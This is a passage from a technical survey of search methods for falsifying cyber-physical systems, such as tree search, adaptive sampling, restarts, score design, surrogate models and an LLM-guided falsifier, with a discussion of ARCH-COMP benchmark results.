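Some tests vary an input during the run, such as a car's throttle, so a search can choose the input for the first seconds before choosing it for the later ones. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) uses this order to combine a bandit rule with hill-climbing. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible decisions and uses a UCB rule to choose which branch to extend.

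On the automatic transmission, they divide a 30-second run into five segments with constant throttle and brake. Three throttle ranges and five brake ranges give 15 regions per segment. Each level of the tree fixes the region for one more segment, so the full tree would have 813,616 nodes. One round goes like this:

1. Start at the root. As long as all 15 children of the current node are in the tree, move to the child with the highest UCB score.
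2. At the first node with missing children, add one of them at random.
3. Run a hill-climbing optimizer for 5 to 15 seconds. The early segments must stay within the regions chosen on the way down, while later segments are free.
4. Give the new node the lowest robustness score found, and update every node above it to the lowest score among its children.

After 20 to 40 rounds without a violation, the search spends up to 300 seconds hill-climbing in the most promising sequence of regions.

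Because nodes have scores instead of failure shares, the UCB rule takes a different form:

1 − R/Rmax + c√(2 ln N / n)

R is the child's lowest score, Rmax is the highest R in the tree, N and n are the visits to the parent and the child, and c is a number that the user sets. Suppose a parent has 20 visits and Rmax is 30. One child has R = 5 and 12 visits, and another has R = 15 and 3 visits. At c = 0.2, the formula gives 0.97 for the first child and 0.78 for the second, so the search picks the first. At c = 1, it gives 1.54 and 1.91, so the search picks the second.

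A second version, with progressive widening, doesn't wait for all 15 children before it goes deeper. At 20 visits, for instance, a node needs only nine. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with three hill-climbing optimizers from Breach, a MATLAB falsification toolbox, and compared them with the same optimizers on their own and with uniform random sampling. They ran ten searches per optimizer, which the table adds up:

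| Requirement | Random | Hill-climbing alone | Tree search | With widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car must not go fast and then brake sharply | 0 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Engine speed must not drop suddenly | 0 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Car must not hold a speed between 53 and 57 | 1 of 10 | 13 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Fuel mixture must not stay off target for 4 seconds | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

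Tree search clearly improves on hill-climbing alone for these requirements, though random sampling beats both on the last one. The UCB rule's contribution to the gain is less clear. With a budget of 20 rounds, the basic version spends the first 15 creating the root's children, so the rule determines the branch in only five rounds. Starting the optimizer in 15 different regions may account for much of the improvement.

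A separate test suggests that the rule does matter when it has more choices to make. With four regions per segment and 60 rounds, 7 of 30 searches succeeded on the first requirement at c = 0.02, where the rule almost ignores uncertainty. At c = 0.2, 19 succeeded, and 20 succeeded at each of c = 0.5 and c = 1.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, group tree search with planning methods, which they consider more suitable for disturbances during a run than for varying environments or starting conditions. TaxiNet's six parameters illustrate the problem. All of them are fixed before the aircraft moves, so a tree could handle one parameter per level, but the order would be arbitrary. (Researchers have also built trees over the parts of a requirement, for cases where its overall score is misleading.)

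### FalStar's adaptive search

Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, question whether a UCB rule suits falsification. A Go program can learn how often a move leads to a win because it reaches many wins in simulated games, but a falsification search needs only one success and has none to learn from before then. They consider it plausible but questionable to use robustness scores in the formula in place of win rates. They also think the formula's deterministic balance between exploration and exploitation is often not the best one for falsification.

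Their alternative, which they implemented in the tool FalStar, also builds an input segment by segment but chooses each segment partly at random. It sorts the possible segments into levels. Level 0 contains only extreme values, such as full throttle with no brake. Level 1 sets one input to the middle of its range and leaves the others at an extreme, and higher levels add quarters, eighths and so on. Each level starts with half the weight of the one before and loses weight as the search rules out its segments. With the six levels used for the transmission, about half of the first choices are extreme values.

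After picking a level, the search chooses with equal probability among four options:

- a segment it hasn't tried at this point in the run
- any segment it has tried
- the tried segment with the lowest score so far
- the tried segment that led to the lowest score after further segments

If an option isn't available, it chooses among the rest.

Ernst and colleagues compared this with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimizer in Breach that draws batches from a normal distribution and adapts its shape. Each method made 50 searches of up to 300 simulations per requirement. These are five of the seven requirements, with the number of successes and the mean number of simulations in successful searches:

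| Requirement | Random | CMA-ES | FalStar, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 30 seconds | 43; 106.6 | 50; 39.7 | 50; 8.5 |
| Speed above 30 in third gear | 50; 41.0 | 50; 13.2 | 50; 33.4 |
| Speed above 40 in fourth gear | 49; 67.0 | 6; 17.8 | 50; 23.4 |
| Car must not hold a speed between 50 and 60 | 19; 151.1 | 50; 145.2 | 50; 86.3 |
| Fuel mixture must recover after throttle changes | 15; 129.1 | 41; 121.0 | 50; 3.9 |

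Over all seven requirements, the adaptive search succeeded in all 350 searches, CMA-ES in 296 and random sampling in 214. CMA-ES did badly on the fourth-gear requirement because the score stays infinite until the car reaches that gear, and a constant score can't guide an optimizer.

The largest gains probably come from the preference for extreme values. Full throttle without braking is the obvious way to exceed a speed limit, and it belongs to level 0. On the fuel system, the requirement applies only after the throttle jumps from below 8.8 to above 40 or back. About 10% of the steps between segments are such jumps if the search draws throttle values uniformly from 0 to 61.2, compared with half if it uses only the two extremes. The preference acts as a prior that failures lie at the edges of the input ranges, and it would be much less useful for a neural network that fails only in moderate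 rain.

### When to restart

Restarting is the simplest way to return to exploration. Whether it helps depends on how the chance of success changes during a search. Uniform random sampling has the same chance of success on every draw, so restarting it makes no difference. Restarting a guided search discards the results it needs to become effective, but the longer the search goes without success, the more likely it is to be stuck.

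Suppose a search gets stuck with probability 0.3 and then never succeeds. It spends its first 20 simulations on an opening sample, which we assume contains no failures. If it isn't stuck, each later simulation has a 4% chance of finding a counterexample. Let w be the number of simulations allowed after the opening sample. One attempt succeeds with probability

P = 0.7 × (1 − 0.96ʷ)

and its average length is

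A = 20 + 0.3w + 0.7 × (1 − 0.96ʷ)/0.04

With unlimited restarts, the mean number of simulations to the first counterexample is A/P:

| Restart after | Mean simulations to success | Success within 300 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 simulations | 123 | 93% |
| 40 | 92 | 97% |
| 60 | 82 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 97% |
| 300 | 174 | 70% |
| never | infinite | 70% |

Restarting very early wastes too many opening samples, while stuck searches use up runs if the restart comes late. The limit makes little difference between 40 and 100 simulations, so an engineer needs only a rough idea of how long a search takes when it doesn't get stuck. An engineer without even that estimate can use the Luby sequence, which makes successive attempts 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, … times some basic length. If the best fixed limit needs N simulations on average, the Luby sequence needs at most N times a factor that grows with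 the logarithm of N.

Standard Bayesian optimization failed in 12 of the F-16 searches, but restarting might have made most of them succeed. If the 38 successful searches all finished within 100 simulations, three attempts of 100 simulations each would raise the success rate from 76% to 99%.

The same reasoning applies to tree search. On the requirement about going fast and then braking, CMA-ES alone succeeded in four of ten 900-second searches, after 209 seconds on average. If those four had all finished within 300 seconds, at least one of three 300-second attempts would succeed 78% of the time, close to the seven out of ten that tree search achieved with the same optimizer. Zhang and colleagues don't compare tree search with restarts at fixed intervals, so their experiment doesn't show whether the tree adds anything beyond restarting.

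### Choosing where to restart: SOAR

A random restart makes no use of where earlier attempts ended, so it can easily lead back to the same local minimum. Stochastic optimization with adaptive restarts (SOAR) uses a Gaussian process to choose the next starting point. Mathesen, Pedrielli and Ng (2017), in *Trust Region Based Stochastic Optimization with Adaptive Restart*, describe an early version:

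1. Simulate a Latin hypercube and fit a Gaussian process to the scores.
2. Start a local search at the point with the highest expected improvement.
3. Fit a linear or quadratic approximation to the score in a small trust region around that point, and simulate the approximation's lowest point.
4. If the score falls about as much as predicted or more, move there and enlarge the region. If it falls by a moderate part of the prediction, move without changing the region's size. Otherwise stay and shrink the region.
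5. Decide whether to continue from step 3 or restart. In case of a restart, add the final point of the local search to the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

Step 5 decides at random whether to continue the local search. The probability of continuing is 1 while the region is at least as large as it was at the start, and otherwise equals the region's current size divided by its initial size. After three successive halvings from the initial size, the chance that the local search is still running is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, so a new search soon replaces one that has stopped improving.

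Since each local search adds only one point, the Gaussian process stays small and quick to fit, but the local searches can take many simulations. The quadratic version estimates slopes and curvature from 2d + 1 simulations for d parameters, or 13 simulations for six parameters. A budget of 300 simulations then allows at most 23 estimates, including those after every restart.

Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues, in *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization*, brought SOAR to falsification, and S-TaLiRo used it in ARCH-COMP. The 2020 competition offers a direct comparison with FalStar's two methods, again with 50 searches of up to 300 simulations. The table uses results from Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report*, for the setting in which the rules restricted the input signals:

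| Requirement | SOAR | FalStar, tree search | FalStar, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 50; 170.3 | 0 | 50; 33.0 |
| Second gear, once engaged, must hold | 49; 17.6 | 50; 2.7 | 26; 125.4 |
| Speed limit over 8 seconds | 39; 207.2 | 29; 166.9 | 50; 82.4 |
| Magnet must settle | 49; 68.0 | 50; 177.4 | 26; 177.0 |
| Chasing Cars, third requirement | 50; 22.4 | 50; 14.4 | 4; 207.5 |

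SOAR is the most consistent of the three on these requirements, with at least 39 successes on each, though it rarely needs the fewest simulations. The adaptive search has an advantage in the first row because constant full throttle barely exceeds the limit. Tree search probably failed there because its optimizer had to bring the throttle close to the maximum in every segment.

On Chasing Cars, the adaptive search depended heavily on a coarse description of the input. It succeeded in all 50 searches, using 6.9 simulations on average, when it could choose signals with two to four segments, but in only four searches when the rules prescribed 20 segments.

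## When the robustness score misleads, and what else can guide a search

An active search saves simulations only if a lower score usually means a failure is closer in the parameter space. CMA-ES had no guidance on the fourth-gear requirement because the score stayed infinite until the car reached that gear. Finite scores can also give no guidance, and some lead the search away from the failure.

### Flat scores, empty passes and sudden jumps

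Under AT51, one of ARCH-COMP's requirements for the automatic transmission, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. AT54 is the same requirement for fourth gear. Because gears are whole numbers, a monitor might score "in first gear" as 0.5 minus the distance between the current gear and 1, which gives 0.5 in first gear and −0.5 in second. A run that stays in first gear for 2.7 seconds then gets the same score, 0.5, as one that stays for 20 seconds, although the shorter stay came close to a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say plateaus of this kind make the two requirements difficult. Uniform random sampling found a violation of AT51 in only one of ten searches, on the 923rd simulation.

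ATheNA combines the robustness score with a hand-written one, but on AT51 and AT54 it gave the robustness score a weight of zero. According to Khandait and colleagues, its developers wrote the hand-written scores after reverse-engineering the models. For AT51, the hand-written score steers the first three throttle settings toward 35%, 0% and 50% and favors hard braking. This removes the plateau, but the engineers need to know roughly where the failure is before the search begins.

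A requirement can also hold vacuously, because the condition it depends on is never met. AT6a, for example, limits the speed to 35 for the first 4 seconds, but only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). A car that reaches 4,500 rpm and a speed of 50 in those 4 seconds scores 1,500. It broke the speed limit and passed only because its engine exceeded 3,000 rpm, yet the high score makes the run look very safe. A search can instead look first for runs that meet the engine condition, then minimize the score of the speed limit among them.

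Vacuous passes are more dangerous when the condition refers to a network's output. For example, a network that misses every pedestrian satisfies the requirement that the car brake within a second whenever the network detects one. The condition should instead refer to the pedestrian in the simulator, whether or not the network detects it.

Perception networks also cause jumps like the one at dusk in the braking example. Rewording the requirement can't remove such a jump, because the car's behavior itself changes abruptly. If the network outputs a confidence for each detection, an engineer could add it to the score, since confidence may fall gradually before the network misses an object. The search is then no longer fully black-box, and the added term doesn't help when the network is wrong but its confidence is high.

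### One signal masking another

If "and" joins parts with different scales, the part with the smaller numbers can hide the others, as the speed hid the engine in Mathesen and colleagues' example. The developers of the falsification tool ForeSee illustrate this with a car that must always stay below sixth gear and below a speed of 130. The car has no sixth gear, so only its speed can cause a violation. Here are five invented runs of a car with four gears:

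| Highest gear | Top speed | Gear margin | Speed margin | Ordinary score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 2 | 60 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 110 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 127 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 127 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 129 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

In fourth gear, the ordinary score is 2 at speeds of 70, 110 and 127, and starts to fall only above 128. The run in third gear at 127 has a higher score than the run in fourth gear at 70, so a search for lower scores would move from the fast car toward the slow one.

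Rescaling the signals to similar sizes, an obvious repair, can make the search worse. ForeSee's developers tried it on a requirement that the speed stay below 135 and the engine below 4,780 rpm. When they multiplied the speed by 100, which puts both signals in the thousands, the standard tool Breach never found a violation. It did best when they divided the speed by 10 or 100, probably because the speed limit is easier to violate and shrinking the speed made its margin set the score. The best scale therefore depends on which part of the requirement can fail, which the engineer doesn't know beforehand.

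Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, scale only the final score. Their tool OGAN trains one neural network to predict scores and another to generate inputs with low predicted scores, and they scale the score because such networks learn better from numbers between 0 and 1. In their example, the speed must stay below 50 for 10 seconds or the engine must exceed 2,700 rpm at some point. A car that peaks at a speed of 5 and 1,000 rpm has a score of 45. Dividing by 2,100, the largest margin either part can have, gives 0.02, which makes the car look close to violating the requirement. They divide by 50, the largest margin of the part that set the score, and get 0.9. This makes the number easier to interpret, but the unscaled margins still determine which part sets it, so in the gear example the gear would still mask the speed.

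Additive scores let every part of a requirement contribute. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) replaces the plain score with a Valued Boolean, a pair of a truth value and a number for how clearly it holds. If two parts hold with margins a and b, the additive rule for "and" gives 1/(1/a + 1/b). The last column of the table applies this rule to the two margins. The score now falls with every increase in speed in fourth gear, and the run in third gear at 127 scores lower than the one at 70. The effect is weak far from the limit, where going from 70 to 110 lowers the score by only 0.12. In tests on benchmark models, which kind of score worked better depended on both the model and the requirement.

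Eddeland and colleagues also point out that two logically equivalent formulas can have different scores. Suppose the speed limit is 50 in third gear or lower and 200 in fourth. An engineer can write this in two ways:

- (low gear and speed below 50) or (not low gear and speed below 200)
- (if low gear, then speed below 50) and (if not low gear, then speed below 200)

Let the score for "low gear" be 3.5 minus the gear, which is 0.5 in third. A car in third gear at 40 scores 0.5 under the "or" version and 10 under the "and" version. At 49 the scores are 0.5 and 1. The "or" score stays the same, while the "and" score falls as the car approaches its limit. Rewriting the formula takes little effort, so it is worth trying before changing the search algorithm.

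### ForeSee's search over the parts of a requirement

ForeSee avoids comparing margins from different signals by scoring one part of the requirement numerically and checking only whether the others are true or false. For "and", the score is the chosen part's margin if the other parts hold. If any of them fails, the run is a counterexample. For "always (A or B)" with A chosen, the score is the smallest margin of A over the moments when B is false. Whichever part ForeSee chooses, a negative score still means a violation. In the gear example, choosing the speed gives scores of 60, 20, 3, 3 and 1 for the five runs, so a faster run never gets a higher score.

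The best part to follow isn't known in advance, so ForeSee treats the choice as a bandit problem. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) had used a bandit to choose between the two sides of a single "and" or "or". ForeSee extends the idea to nested formulas by Monte Carlo tree search. The tree search in the previous section divided up the inputs, whereas each branch here is a part of the formula:

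1. Start from the whole requirement and move down to one of its parts, then to a part of that part, until an elementary inequality is reached. ForeSee tries each branch once and then selects by the upper confidence bound.
2. Run CMA-ES for a few rounds, using the score for the chosen part.
3. Reward the branch by how far the score fell relative to its highest value, and return to step 1.

In the gear example, a fall from 60 to 1 on the speed branch gives a reward of 0.98, and a fall from 3 to 2 on the gear branch gives 0.33. ForeSee therefore uses more of its later simulations on the speed branch. The reward is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the units.

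ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements. Both tools used CMA-ES, and each ran 30 searches of up to 15 minutes per requirement. ForeSee succeeded more often on 25 requirements and led by at least 15 searches on about half of the 30. On four requirements, Breach succeeded at most twice and ForeSee at least 29 times. When they multiplied signals by powers of ten in six of the requirements, Breach's success rate changed greatly, while ForeSee's hardly changed.

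This is good evidence that masking causes many failed searches and that ForeSee largely fixes the problem. It doesn't show how common masking is, because the developers chose only requirements that combine at least two signals. ForeSee also did much worse than Breach on one requirement whose parts all had to fail at once. No single part was a good guide to that failure, so ForeSee wasted the time it spent comparing them. The method also doesn't help with AT51, where the gear is the only signal and its score is flat.

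### Learning the dynamics: FReaK

All these repairs still reduce a simulation to one number. A 33-second transmission simulation, recorded every hundredth of a second, produces about 10,000 values for speed, engine speed and gear. Bayesian optimization fits its model only to the scores. Other tools use the recorded values to model the system itself, then search for failures in that model, which runs much faster than the simulator.

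ARIsTEO, built for simulations that take hours, fits a simple formula that predicts the next output from a few recent inputs and outputs. It searches this formula for a violation, then checks the violation in the original simulator. If the simulator doesn't reproduce it, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the formula.

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) introduced FReaK, which uses a richer model that is still linear. Many nonlinear systems become linear, or nearly so, when the model tracks suitable functions of the state as well as the state. Suppose x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ in each step and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ + x₁². The square makes the system nonlinear. But if the model also tracks z = x₁², then z becomes 0.81z and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ + z, so every update is linear. To build a Koopman model of an unknown system, one chooses a list of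 functions and fits the linear updates to simulation data. The fit is usually approximate.

FReaK's search goes like this:

1. Run one random simulation and fit the Koopman model to its record.
2. Compute the set of states that the model can reach with the allowed inputs. For linear models this is a manageable calculation.
3. Combine this set with the requirement and find the trajectory with the lowest score.
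4. Run that trajectory's starting state and input in the real simulator. If the run is safe, add its record to the data, refit the model and return to step 2.

Step 3 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Wherever the score takes a minimum or maximum, variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which value is the smallest or largest. The solver finds the best trajectory in the model without following the score downhill, so, unlike CMA-ES, it doesn't get stuck in local minima or on plateaus. This probably explains much of FReaK's success on the gear requirements. In the 2025 competition, it found violations of AT51 in all ten searches after 8.7 simulations on average, and of AT54 after 2.4.

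FReaK needed fewer expected simulations than every participating tool on 16 of the 19 benchmarks from the 2022 competition. But the solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. Twenty such variables have about a million combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them without trying them. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, identify the solving step as the bottleneck and speed it up with linear approximations that avoid whole-number variables.

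*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) argues for fitting a model directly to the nonlinear dynamics, so that the model's gradients can guide the search. Any such model, like a Gaussian process, can miss a failure that occurs only in conditions no run has covered. The competition's systems include neural networks that control a magnet and a steam condenser, but none that interprets camera images.

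CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, gets more information from each simulation without modeling the system. It trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the input step by step. After each step, a monitor estimates how much the system's latest behavior contributed to a violation, and the agent receives this estimate as its reward instead of waiting for a score at the end of the simulation.

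### LLM-Falsifier

An engineer who wants to break a speed limit of 120 knows to try full throttle. The methods described so far treat the throttle as an unnamed number between 0 and 100, so they can't use that knowledge unless someone builds it in. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, gives a language model the names of the inputs and has it choose the next simulation.

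The program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the simulation files and puts them in a prompt with the requirement. For the transmission, the language model replies with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. The program runs the simulation with these numbers and adds the result to the next prompt, which lists the ten most recent runs in order. Each entry contains the input, the score, the values of the relevant outputs at a few times, and the critical time.

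The critical time is the moment that determines the score. For "always" it is the moment with the smallest margin, and for "and" it comes from the part with the smaller score. In a nested requirement, the program follows the formula down to the innermost part. For example, a requirement might be "always, during 10 seconds, x must reach at least 0 between 1 and 3 seconds later". If the smallest margin belongs to second 2, and x is highest in the corresponding window (seconds 3 to 5) at second 3, the critical time is 3. Lowering x at that moment would lower the score. In the transmission run that stayed just below the limit of 120, the score came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds, according to the prompt.

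To find out which information matters, the researchers tested four versions of the prompt with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each version adds something to the one before. The table gives the number of successes in ten searches and the mean number of simulations in successful ones:

| Requirement | Inputs and scores only | Plus requirement and names | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
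|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 seconds (AT1) | 9; 25.2 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| Speed limit over 8 seconds (AT6b) | 5; 60.2 | 9; 50.7 | 10; 14.2 | 10; 9.3 |
| Chasing Cars, third requirement | 10; 14.7 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |
| Chasing Cars, fifth requirement | 10; 12.0 | 5; 59.0 | 4; 49.5 | 7; 29.0 |
| Fourth gear must hold (AT54) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On AT1, the names and the requirement account for nearly all the improvement. On AT6b, the car must gain speed without exceeding 3,000 rpm, and information about how speed and engine speed responded to earlier inputs helps more than the names. The fifth Chasing Cars requirement, which nests several conditions, is an exception, because the small model did best on it when given only numbers.

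The main comparison used the full prompt with a larger model, gpt-5-mini. This combination ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the best tools of the 2025 competition, including two ties with FReaK. It never succeeded on AT51, AT54, the steam condenser or a looser version of the magnet requirement, which allows a larger position error and is therefore harder to violate. On the standard magnet requirement, it succeeded in one of ten searches, after 97 simulations, while uniform random sampling succeeded every time and needed 38.6 simulations on average.

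### How much the language model adds

On six requirements, LLM-Falsifier found a violation on the first simulation in every search. A numerical search can start with extreme values, though Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues consider first-simulation success essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimizer because it has no information yet. ATheNA's hand-written scores for these six requirements all push inputs toward the ends of their ranges. If throttle and brake each stay at one end for the whole run, there are only four combinations to try, and one of them violates AT1. On one of the six, a variant of the magnet requirement, gpt-5-nano also succeeded on the first simulation with the prompt that contained no names, so knowing what the inputs meant can't have been necessary there.

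The results on AT6a are more impressive, because full throttle would push the engine past 3,000 rpm. LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 simulations on average, FReaK 7.4 and random sampling 74.4. On a Chasing Cars requirement with four conditions joined by "and", LLM-Falsifier needed 9.0 simulations and FReaK 110.5. In its written reasoning on AT6a, an open model correctly planned to keep the engine slow while exceeding the speed limit early. This is only indirect evidence about gpt-5-mini, because OpenAI doesn't release that model's full reasoning.

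The limit of 100 simulations per search, compared with 1,500 for the other tools, doesn't affect the 14 first places, because all ten searches succeeded on each of those requirements. It may explain the failures on AT51 and AT54, where the successful random searches needed more than 900 simulations on average, but not the poor result on the standard magnet requirement, where a random search usually succeeds within 100.

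With gpt-5-mini, each step of LLM-Falsifier took 81.8 seconds on average on the transmission. A search on AT6b needed 4.7 simulations and so took more than six minutes. Random sampling needed 251 simulations, which would take about 23 seconds at the speed Abbas and colleagues measured for their transmission model. With a driving simulator that takes a minute per run, the same numbers of simulations would take about 11 minutes with LLM-Falsifier and more than four hours with random sampling. FReaK needed 6.2 simulations on this requirement, which at a minute each would take about six minutes plus its own computing time. If that computing time is negligible, LLM-Falsifier would be faster than FReaK only if each simulation took more than about four minutes.

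The benchmarks may also have been in the language models' training data. The transmission model and its requirements have been public for about a decade, and ARCH-COMP's public archive includes inputs that violate them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't list this among their limitations. The prompt experiment can't rule it out, because the version that adds names also adds the exact formula, which a model could recognize. The models' failures on AT51 and AT54 suggest that they weren't simply reproducing published solutions, but they might still have done so for the easier requirements. A fairer test would use an unpublished system with equally meaningful names, such as a new vehicle whose failures don't occur at full throttle.

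## Results of the ARCH-COMP falsification competition

In ARCH-COMP, several tools try to falsify the same requirements with the same simulation budget, and uniform random sampling serves as a baseline. The results therefore directly measure how many simulations active search saves. In 2025, the best tool needed about a tenth as many simulations as random sampling on a typical requirement. The annealing and Bayesian entries usually needed more simulations than random sampling.

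The competition has run every year since 2014, and reports on its falsification category go back to 2017. The teams agree on the benchmarks, run their own tools on their own computers, and submit the inputs that caused violations. In 2020, according to Ernst and colleagues, each tool made 50 searches per requirement, with up to 300 simulations per search. Under the current rules, each tool makes ten searches of up to 1,500 simulations. The higher limit gives tools a better chance of finding rarer failures, but ten searches provide less evidence of how reliably a tool succeeds.

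### Benchmarks and input formats

Most of the benchmarks are models in Simulink, a graphical simulation program from the makers of MATLAB. The search usually controls a signal that changes during the run:

| Benchmark | What the search varies | Example of a requirement | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission (AT) | Throttle and brake | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | None |
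| Fuel control (AFC) | Throttle and a constant engine speed | Fuel mixture stays close to its target | None |
| Levitating magnet (NN) | Target position | Magnet settles near the target after a change | Controller |
| Chasing cars (CC) | Throttle and brake of the first of five cars | Gap between the last two cars never exceeds 40 | None |
| Steam condenser (SC) | One input between 3.99 and 4.01 | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 for the last 5 seconds | Controller |
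| Pacemaker (PM) | Desired lower limit of the heart rate | Between 8 and 15 paced beats in 10 seconds | None |
| Synthetic (SB), since 2025 | One or two signals | Five artificial requirements | The whole model |

An F-16 benchmark varies three starting angles instead of a signal.

A search works on a finite list of numbers, which must be converted into an input signal. The competition has two formats for this. In the free format (Instance 1), each team chooses its own encoding, which should be reasonable and not rely on knowledge of the solution. In the fixed format (Instance 2), the rules prescribe the encoding. For example, the chasing cars get new throttle and brake values every 5 seconds, for a total of 20 steps.

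The input format can matter more than the search algorithm. Random sampling found a violation of AT51, the first-gear requirement, in only one of ten searches in the free format. In the fixed format it found one in all ten, after 20.5 simulations on average. The fixed format lets the throttle jump from one value to another, which probably causes brief gear changes more often than a smooth signal does. On the magnet, the fixed format was harder, with the mean rising from 38.6 simulations to 277.2.

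### Checking the counterexamples

Since 2021 the organizers have rerun the submitted inputs with a separate validator, which checks whether each input stays within its allowed range, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported score agrees with that result. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, found no sign of cheating in these checks, but they did find several kinds of error.

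FalCAuN, which learns a finite automaton that imitates the system, samples the signals only at certain moments. If an event that must eventually happen falls between two samples, FalCAuN can report a violation that didn't occur. ARIsTEO had legal inputs rejected because of rounding. On one fuel-control requirement, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the tool chose values just under this limit. The prescribed file format rounded them up to exactly 61.2, so the validator rejected them.

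The validator also made mistakes. It rejected several magnet counterexamples that the organizers confirmed by hand. The participant who wrote the validator had left the competition, and the organizers didn't have time to debug it fully. In 2026, it still couldn't check the F-16 or synthetic benchmarks.

Some results still conflict. On the fuel-control requirement AFC27, random sampling found no violation in ten searches. Part-X, the method in Ψ-TaLiRo that fits local models to parts of the parameter space, reported violations in all ten and estimated that 59% to 73% of the space violates the requirement. These results can't both be correct for the same problem, and the validator confirmed none of Part-X's ten counterexamples.

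Older results deserve more caution because nobody checked them in this way. In 2020, ARIsTEO's first simulation violated the steam condenser's requirement in all 50 searches. In 2025, it found no violation in any of ten searches. The written requirement was the same and the reports describe the same type of model, but they don't explain the difference in results.

### How random sampling did in 2025

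In the free format, the organizers report results for random sampling on 18 requirements. It succeeded in all ten searches on 12 of them, in some searches on four (AT51, AT54, CCx and PM), and in none on two (AT1 and CC4). In their comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show zero successes for random sampling on four other requirements, but these zeros represent missing data because nobody had run it on them.

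For random sampling, the mean number of simulations also indicates how common failures are. A mean of 7.6 on AT2 suggests that about 13% of inputs violate it, and a mean of 251.3 on AT6b suggests about 0.4%. On AT1, ten searches made a total of 15,000 draws without finding a violation, so by the 3/n rule less than 0.02% of inputs violate it.

The table compares random sampling with four tools in the free format. ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimization, and ATheNA uses simulated annealing with a partly hand-written score. ARIsTEO and FReaK both search a model fitted to the system's recorded behavior. Each cell gives the number of successes in ten searches and the mean number of simulations in successful ones:

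| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | ATheNA | ARIsTEO | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit over 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10; 4.8 |
| AT2: engine speed limit | 10; 7.6 | 10; 9.7 | 10; 220.7 | 10; 29.0 | 10; 2.1 |
| AT51: first gear must hold | 1; 923.0 | 0 | 4; 340.2 | 0 | 10; 8.7 |
| AT6b: speed limit at low engine speed | 10; 251.3 | 9; 544.6 | 9; 191.8 | 5; 397.0 | 10; 6.2 |
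| NN: magnet must settle | 10; 38.6 | 10; 366.9 | 10; 321.9 | 4; 49.8 | 10; 2.0 |
| CC4: last car must regularly keep its distance | 0 | 0 | 1; 561.0 | 0 | 10; 176.7 |
| CC5: nested conditions on two gaps | 10; 28.5 | 10; 42.3 | 10; 75.1 | 10; 31.4 | 10; 48.2 |
| CCx: all four gaps must stay above 7.5 | 7; 338.1 | 10; 232.2 | 10; 146.0 | 7; 319.7 | 10; 110.5 |

FReaK was the best entrant on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared. Random sampling always violated 12 of the requirements, and FReaK needed fewer simulations than random sampling on 11 of those. It needed fewer by a factor of 3 to 40 on those 11, and the median factor over all 12 was about 10. The difference was far larger on AT1, where a random search would need at least 5,000 simulations on average and FReaK needed 4.8. The exception was CC5, where ARIsTEO was the best entrant but random sampling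 needed slightly fewer simulations than any entrant.

ConBO-LS and ATheNA each needed more simulations on average than random sampling on 11 of those 12 requirements. For ConBO-LS, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and on several requirements it usually succeeded within its initial sample. ATheNA's disadvantage is clearer, since it needed 29 times as many simulations as random sampling on AT2 and about eight times as many on the magnet.

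On the six harder requirements, ConBO-LS succeeded more often than random sampling on three and less often on one. ATheNA succeeded more often than random sampling on four and less often on one. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern agrees with the 2011 finding by Abbas and colleagues that random sampling is hard to beat when failures are common and that guided search becomes useful when they are rare.

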